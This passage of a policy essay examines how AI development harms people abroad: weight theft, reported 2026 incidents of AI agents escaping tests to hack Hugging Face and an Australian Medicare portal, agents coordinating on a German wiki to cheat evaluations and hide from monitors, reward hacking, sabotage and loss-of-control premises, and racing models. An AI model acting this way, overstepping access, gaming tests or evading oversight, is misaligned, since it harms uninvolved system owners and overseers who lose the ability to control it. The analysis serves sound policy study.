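and chooses *x* = 10(*s* + *k*), up to the maximum of 10. If *s* is 0.25 and *k* is zero, it chooses 2.5, which leaves 56.25 units of expected harm abroad. If *k* is 0.5, it chooses 7.5, and the harm abroad falls to 18.75. Once *k* reaches 0.75, the government takes as much precaution as the world would want, even though three quarters of the physical harm would fall on foreigners. (This treats the strategic loss as a transfer to a rival, so it does not count towards the world's total harm.)

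Foreigners may therefore have less reason to complain about weight theft than about British sulphur, which did not deprive Britain of a comparable advantage. But the strategic motive for preventing theft has limits, because strict security slows research and a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of a rival may prefer speed. Competition between companies also discourages strict security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on developers' safety claims, favours SL3 for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Its author thinks only SL5 would give real assurance, but would not want even a cautious company to adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would put that company under pressure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign in 2026 that the government would force developers to do more.

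### How much a theft adds

Thieves would gain little from stealing a model's weights if they could download a similarly capable model for free. The value of a theft therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had first reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model had since reached 368.

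The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Barry, covers a newer model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two studies used different tests, so their different figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

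A criminal who wants a capable model without safeguards can therefore get an open-weight one legally a few months after the best closed models reach the same level, so stealing a closed model mostly saves the thief those months. GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

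These estimates understate the head start because they measure the gap to models that the public can already use. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Barry's estimate for hacking is six or seven months, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Together, these give a head start of about eight months. The figure is rough because it combines facts about different models.

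AISI describes the gap of a few months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good. Theft can take that time away. Countries whose companies get access to new models late, or not at all, have less chance to prepare even when no theft occurs.

The loss is greatest if abilities arrive in jumps, because someone who stole a model just after a jump could have an ability that few defenders had prepared for. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. AISI cautions that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind does not predict when they will match these two models.

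Stolen weights lose value as open-weight models catch up. A thief who could steal every new model would keep the advantage, so developers have to keep each new model secure. If open-weight models caught up completely, stolen weights would add almost nothing to what attackers already had, and foreign governments would have much less reason to care how well developers guard their models.

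## Misaligned models inside the developer

A model can also harm outsiders without anyone stealing it. Developers run many of their models as agents, which write and run software, look at the result and try something else. An agent with internet access can do this on other people's computers. Researchers call an agent's behaviour misaligned when it conflicts with what the developer intended. Such behaviour can harm the owners of those computers, even if they have never been the developer's customers.

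### Why internal models have fewer restraints

Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than released ones so that staff can test what they can do. They can also be harder to supervise. Training involves far more attempts at tasks than staff could read, and agents that help with research may need access to company systems that customers cannot use.

Developers try to contain the risk by testing models in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from other systems. But some tasks need internet access, and a sandbox without it may still share a network with machines that are online.

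An agent can misuse such a connection without a hostile purpose. In training, software scores a model's attempts at a task and reinforces whatever scored well. Models sometimes learn to raise the score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In a well-known early example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. That did no harm, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers could take a similar shortcut by breaking into a stranger's server that might hold the answers to its task.

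### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, set out the dangers of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced models to be used first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. Researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in an AI company. A company whose model can do that work gets ahead of its rivals, then uses the improved model to extend its lead. At some point it may prefer to keep its best models to itself.

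Their main fear is that a company could unknowingly hand this research to a scheming model, by which they mean one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer does not share. While doing its assigned work, the model could gain access and resources that nobody meant it to have. The company might even use it in place of safety researchers to look for faults like its own.

Anthropic has listed more specific ways this could go wrong, which METR summarised in its review of the company's report on sabotage by its models. A model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use, or corrupt the data that trains its successors. None of these would be a catastrophe at the time, but Anthropic is concerned that they could make one possible later.

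Stix and colleagues describe a second danger, in which a company's internal AI gives the company enough unnoticed power to disrupt democratic institutions. This could happen even if the model does exactly what the company wants.

They describe both dangers as "negative externalities for society and national security" and say they have no particular country's security in mind. They do not discuss trade, but their remedies are nearly all process standards. Developers would test for scheming before staff could use a model, limit who had access to it, set up bodies to oversee its use, share safety information with selected government agencies, and plan for emergencies with governments.

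The argument had little evidence behind it in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. They thought it plausible that companies were running internal models with minimal scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but had found no public evidence either way. The incidents of 2026 provided some evidence, though mostly about a kind of misalignment they had excluded. The models were mainly trying to complete their assigned tasks, in ways their developers would never have approved. Scheming in Apollo's sense does not seem to have been the cause.

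### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented incidents of 2026 all involved OpenAI's models.

| Victim | Date | What the models were doing | Victim's country | Damage | Delay before OpenAI gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | A test of hacking ability | United States | Models ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories | About ten days |
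| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Research on medical spending | Australia | Access to non-public files, with no sign that personal data was among them | 12 weeks |
| DseWiki | About two months, including June | Tasks in internal evaluations | Germany | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | At least two months, and only after a press report |

Hugging Face, an American company founded by French entrepreneurs, hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have had no known solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release this research model, so pre-release product tests would not have applied to it.

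The models left their test environment, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers. They gained full control of at least one server and obtained passwords and similar credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public notice to add four accounts on four other services.

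Hugging Face found no evidence that the models had tampered with its public models, datasets or software, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. People in many countries download these files, so tampering could have spread the harm well beyond one company.

OpenAI found no motive beyond passing the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read that the grading software would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

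The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated through an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Some refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing. Others objected in their written reasoning that the intrusion was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told them to.

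OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty saw no need to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

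Hugging Face investigated the damage to its own systems, so the evidence of that damage does not come only from OpenAI. The evidence about causes is weaker. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how its agents had behaved, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the investigators also had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard they can press it.

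### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the portal lets anyone generate statistics on its use. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then obtained both public and non-public data from the portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. This happened on 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in Australia.

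OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI told the Australians by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most, but not all, of the delay.

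Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the agent's access as unauthorised. He also said there was no evidence so far that it had reached personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

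Some security researchers doubted that "hacking" was the right word. The journalist Alexander Martin examined archived copies of the site for *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. Albanese had also said that the agent wrote files to the server. These may have been temporary image files, which the archived copies show the site had long created whenever a visitor asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could not see why an agent reading a website deserved so much attention.

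OpenAI's email of 10 September partly answers this. The company told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had little reason to invent such a detail about its own model, so the agent probably did write a file on purpose. Later that month, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) conceded that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. The guest entrance may still have made the first step trivial. When the researchers raised their doubts, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs, which could settle the matter.

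The agent's assignment is more worrying than the size of the breach, because the agent was doing ordinary research, which better precautions around hacking tests would not have covered. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found the same pattern elsewhere. In May and June, agents that it linked to OpenAI used real attack techniques against the Australian health institute, a university library in New Mexico and a public data site called Data USA while trying to look up mundane information. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

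### The German wiki and other cases

DseWiki is a little-used German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

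The independent researchers who studied the wiki noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI. They inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew weeks or months before it said anything. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. On 7 September the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

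These edits did far less damage than the breach of Hugging Face. They wasted the moderators' time and filled a public site with rubbish. But the moderators, who had no connection with OpenAI's work, had to clean up after its agents.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's test models entered the systems of three outside organisations. These disclosures make it hard to blame the whole problem on one careless company. Axios does not name the victims or their countries, so it is unclear from its account whether the harm crossed a border.

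Another incident was connected with a test by Britain's AISI on 28 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as separate from incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. AISI is less clearly an uninvolved foreign party than Services Australia, because it chooses to test other countries' models and so has a small part in their development.

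*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. The four newest involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. The cluster in May and June may reflect a few unusually bad training runs, in which case the rate could fall. The true number of cases could also be higher than 19, because outsiders mostly hear of the cases a company finds and decides to publish.

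### Who was harmed, and where

The Australian and German cases show that producing AI in one country can harm others. OpenAI's models interfered with computers on two other continents while in training or evaluation in the United States, and this did not depend on whether Australians or Germans used ChatGPT.

These cases do not show that most of the harm falls abroad. The worst breach by far hit an American company, and at least two of the sites in Transluce's findings were also American. Americans also had their own reasons to respond. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and two members of Congress wrote to ask whether there had been others. There are too few cases to calculate what share of the harm is domestic, especially since the developer chose which ones to publish.

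Each of these harms crossed a border, as acid rain did. But Scandinavians knew they were downwind of British power stations, whereas Services Australia could not have known that an American company's agent would seek out its statistics. The agent went there because of the question it was working on, and another question might have led it to a server in Brazil or Japan. Many countries therefore share the risk, even though any one incident of this size harms only a few.

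The victims also knew little about the cause. Hugging Face saw an intruder but could not tell whose it was, and the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI, the company responsible. American law did not require OpenAI to tell the victims. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

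### From breaches to loss of control

Many AI researchers fear something much larger than a few breached servers. By loss of control they mean a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems that are doing serious harm. A catastrophe of that kind could reach every country. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to it, but getting from them to a global catastrophe takes several more premises:

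1. Models come to pursue harmful aims that outlast a single task, or pursue ordinary tasks so forcefully that the effect is as bad.
2. They become able to keep operating after people have noticed them and are trying to shut them down.
3. Developers do not improve their safeguards fast enough to prevent this.
4. The resulting damage spreads too far for governments and companies to contain or repair.

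Evidence from 2026 only weakly supports the premise about lasting aims. OpenAI described the models behind the Hugging Face breach as "hyperfocused" on one test, but it also found that some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. The agents on the German wiki tried to evade the people deleting their pages. Both behaviours look a little like what Apollo feared, though either could have come from an attempt to pass a test.

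METR has produced the most direct evidence on whether models could survive an attempt to shut them down. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the models plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

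METR did not think the models could have kept it going. They lacked the strategic judgment and reliability to withstand a serious investigation, according to the summary of METR's findings in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR warned that this could change within months. The Hugging Face breach broadly fits that assessment. Unauthorised activity went on for about two months without anyone at OpenAI putting the signs together. Once an alert on 19 July led to a proper investigation, OpenAI began shutting down the test runs the same day. However, these agents do not seem to have been trying to survive, so the episode is a poor test of what a model that was trying could do.

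OpenAI's findings on safeguards are fairly encouraging. The monitoring that covered most of its internal coding agents did not cover the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. If so, much of the danger came from leaving out protections that the company already had.

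These results probably make the safeguards look better than they are. OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different. The monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. Nolan reports that OpenAI found this reasoning can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour in Astra, a newer model. Monitoring also depends on people taking the alerts seriously, which OpenAI's staff failed to do on 27 June.

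The premise that the damage would be beyond repair has the least evidence. Hugging Face contained the intrusion while still investigating it. Of these incidents, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems came closest to Apollo's scenario. Agents gained full control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, but OpenAI's summary describes no attempt to influence how the company would train later models, the step that would let misalignment pass from one generation to the next.

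OpenAI takes the larger danger seriously. It called the breach a "warning shot" and said that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". It also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. That set its research back somewhat, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as publicity. Krueger worries that people will keep putting off the problem when the next incident will involve a smarter AI. Ciaran Martin was sceptical about the Medicare case, but someone could share his doubts about it and still fear what later models might do.

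All four premises have to hold, so moderate differences of opinion about each one multiply. Two people could agree on every fact about the summer of 2026 and still reach very different estimates. For illustration, someone who gives each premise a one-in-two chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 6 per cent. Someone who gives each a one-in-five chance puts it at 0.16 per cent, roughly 40 times lower.

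A global catastrophe would also change what the producing country has to gain from precaution. In the earlier model, a government that counts only harm at home chooses *x* = 10*s*. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if the harm fell equally on everyone, *s* would be 0.04 and the American government would choose a precaution level of just 0.4 out of 10. Now suppose that the expected harm is *m* times as large:

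*x*²/2 + *sm*(100 − 10*x*).

The government then chooses *x* = 10*sm*, up to the maximum of 10, which it reaches when *m* is 25. Even a government that cared nothing for foreigners would have reason to take every precaution if it accepted the premises, because its 4 per cent share of an enormous harm would still be enormous. A foreign government that wanted stricter rules would mainly have to persuade the producing country that the danger was real. Persuasion would not help with breaches as small as the Australian one, because the producing country could accept every fact and still have little reason of its own to prevent another.

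## Creation of hazardous capabilities

A developer that prevents theft and contains every agent could still raise the risk to people abroad just by building a model with a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. Other developers may then reach the same ability sooner, or with less care, than they otherwise would, and people could be harmed without ever encountering the first developer's model.

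Hacking is a good ability to test this on, because it is measurable and several developers made large advances in it during 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff may have had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. The February date is uncertain because AI Productivity's *Anthropic Employees Have Been Testing an Internal System Called Mythos Since February* relied on talk among Anthropic's users. In internal testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities on its own, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

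Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model without releasing the model to the public, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* calls a first for the company. It gave access to a group of technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had a similarly capable model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

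### The British tests, April to December 2026

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

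| Month of report (2026) | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 finished runs |
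| December | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

The May figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version of Mythos Preview also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which the April version had failed to do.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways, because nobody defends the network and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access.

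AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the test with a security firm, followed many of the practices that defenders recommend, and planted no weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to break in (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Although AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, it judged that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". OpenAI gives this rating to models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

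How soon other developers caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Kimi K3, a model that anyone could soon download, came out 100 days after Anthropic's announcement and completed the same attack once.

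On a different test, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked them to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The best American models got as far as running code of their own choosing for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

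### How one developer's advance raises risk elsewhere

An advance can help other developers by proving that a result is possible. Once one developer has built a model that can hack into a company unaided, its rivals know that they wouldn't be spending money on something impossible. This probably mattered little for hacking in 2026. GPT-5.5 followed Claude Mythos so closely that OpenAI must already have been far along. AISI also thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Proof should matter more for an ability that takes a large, deliberate effort to develop.

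Ideas also spread when engineers change employers, publish papers and talk to friends. An engineer who moves to a company abroad can take along years of experience of what works without stealing any files. This is hard to measure because knowledge doesn't leave the kind of trail a download does.

Followers can imitate a finished model too, by copying features they can see or by distilling its answers.

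The remaining route is competition. A developer that fears coming second may test less, spend less on security or release sooner. If it does, one company's progress has made another company's model more dangerous without any knowledge passing between them.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

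A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, because the team gets *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*). The cut therefore gains it *εse*/μ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

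*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its safety alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins and needs only enough speed to keep the second from overtaking it. Its safety is Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

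| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when they have more information about each other's progress. If that is right, published results like AISI's could add to the danger by showing developers how close their rivals are, although the model leaves out what defenders learn from the same results.

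An advance can make the AI race safer or more dangerous, depending on who makes it. A leader that pulls further ahead can take more precautions, while a follower that catches up forces the leader to drop some. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview loosely fits the first case, though the company gave the model's danger as its reason, not the size of its lead.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model gives every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which implies that a disaster hurts them all equally. The model therefore assumes that the harm is global and cannot be evidence for it. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which did not fit hacking in 2026, when several companies built dangerous models.

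Finally, it assumes that safety precautions slow development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same assumption but disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, partly because one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting, however large the shared catastrophe would be. If that is right, a government that would take every precaution if it were acting alone may neglect even an enormous risk to its own people when it has a rival.

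### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot accepted a tradeoff for the sake of safety in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both before publishing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

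*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how removing hacking skills affected the model. Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 per cent. The share of failures doubled, but the published version was still very good at hacking. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so general training had added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

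Unlike the emission controls on Scharpf's steel mill, this production choice changes the product. A foreign regulator could test the published model and set a maximum score, which would be a product standard. But the regulator could not tell from the 81 per cent score alone that Moonshot had removed anything without the unfiltered version for comparison. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect did not necessarily survive further training by someone else. The same could be true of filtering to limit hacking.

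The unfiltered version also existed inside Moonshot, where a limit on published models would not apply to it.

Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already existed, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable rises each time a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, even if Moonshot has learned nothing from that model.

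### Whether the harm comes from production or from use

On one view, a model's hazardous capabilities harm nobody until someone uses them, so any resulting harm is product harm, and the right response is to regulate who may use a model and for what.

One way to check whether a harm comes from training or internal deployment is to ask whether it could still happen if the developer never let outsiders use its model. Distillation mostly fails this test, because followers need the model's answers. So does the upward drift in Moonshot's standard, which depends on what competitors have made public. Both are better classed as product harms that spread to other products.

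A model that never goes on sale can still lead other developers to build hazardous ones. Engineers can take what they learn from it to other developers. Outsiders who hear of the result learn that the capability is possible, and Anthropic's announcement shows that they can hear of it without being able to buy the model. Racing pressure requires even less, because rivals need not know what the model can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis of an AI race, teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities may still cut their precautions when there are many teams or much enmity between them. Someone would still have to do the damage later, but they would use another developer's model, so rules on the use of the first model would not prevent it.

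Some costs also come before any attack. AISI called investment in cyber defence "vital" when it published its results for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. If a British hospital pays for stronger defences because a company in California has built a model that is better at hacking, it has lost that money even if nobody ever attacks it.

### Rivals who were close behind

GPT-5.5 is good evidence that someone else would soon have built what Anthropic built. Moonshot's experience also suggests this, since its model kept most of its hacking ability after the hacking data was removed. Any company that trains a model to program very well may also make it fairly good at hacking.

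A developer adds less harm when a rival would soon have built the same ability. If the ability causes *h* units of expected harm a month and the rival would have built it *T* months later, the first developer is responsible for *hT* units rather than for all the harm that follows. With GPT-5.5 as the rival, *T* was at most a few weeks.

But American rules would apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a foreign government that wants stricter ones should ask how long the ability would have taken to appear outside the United States. Judging by Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones, the lag was about 100 days, and it was longer on the exploit test. If Moonshot learned from American models, the ability would have taken even longer to appear without them.

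A hundred days is a meaningful delay. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length grows by about 60 per cent in 100 days. The argument from rivals is also flawed, because if every company used it, none would be responsible for an ability that they all built.

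### Benefits that also cross borders

The same models find flaws that defenders can fix, and a fix for an operating system helps its users in every country. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. At that point, foreigners may well have gained more from the new models than they had lost.

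Three weeks later, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so the rise is evidence that capable models have spread, but not that criminals already have abilities close to those of Mythos Preview.

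Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (described in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A software fix also protects only those who install it. A large software company with early access to AI models can fix its products before an attack, while a small clinic abroad with old computers may remain exposed because it never gets the fix.

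The benefits of these models weaken the case against developing them. But the benefits and harms both come from later use, so it is inconsistent to count the benefits while dismissing the harms for that reason. A foreign government that counts both would not obviously be better off without the models. It has a clearer interest in how quickly the capability spreads, and in whether its own defenders get the model, or at least the fixes, before attackers get an equally capable one.

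## Whether harm abroad gives a country a claim on foreign AI development

A country can suffer from what happens abroad without having any right to control what happens there. It is exposed to a harm if the harm could reach its people or property. It has an interest in preventing the harm if stricter precautions at the source would leave it better off on balance. It is entitled to regulate the source of the harm only if law or fairness allows it to.

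A country can be harmed by a decision made abroad without having a right to control that decision. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, people in other countries can lose their jobs, and their governments may want lower rates, but few people think this entitles those governments to set American interest rates.

### From exposure to interest

The incidents of 2026 settle the question of exposure, since models under test in the United States interfered with computers in Australia and Germany. An importing country needs three more premises before it has an interest in stricter rules for foreign developers:

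1. The producing country's own rules leave some of the harm unprevented.
2. Stricter rules would reduce what is left.
3. The reduction is worth more to the importing country than the benefits it would lose, such as earlier access to better models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the premise that rules could reduce the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well staff can see what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has a reason to believe that careful companies can make AI safe. But his view fits OpenAI's finding that ordinary safeguards would have made its test models far less likely to break into other systems.

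### Whether the producing country will do enough

Americans are also exposed to American developers' mistakes, and the worst breach of 2026 hit an American company. This may be a reason to expect American law to deal with the problem, which would leave foreigners little to ask for.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed that December, both cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reviews their provisions. Large developers must publish a description of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments when they decide whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary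 of the risks from internal use.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
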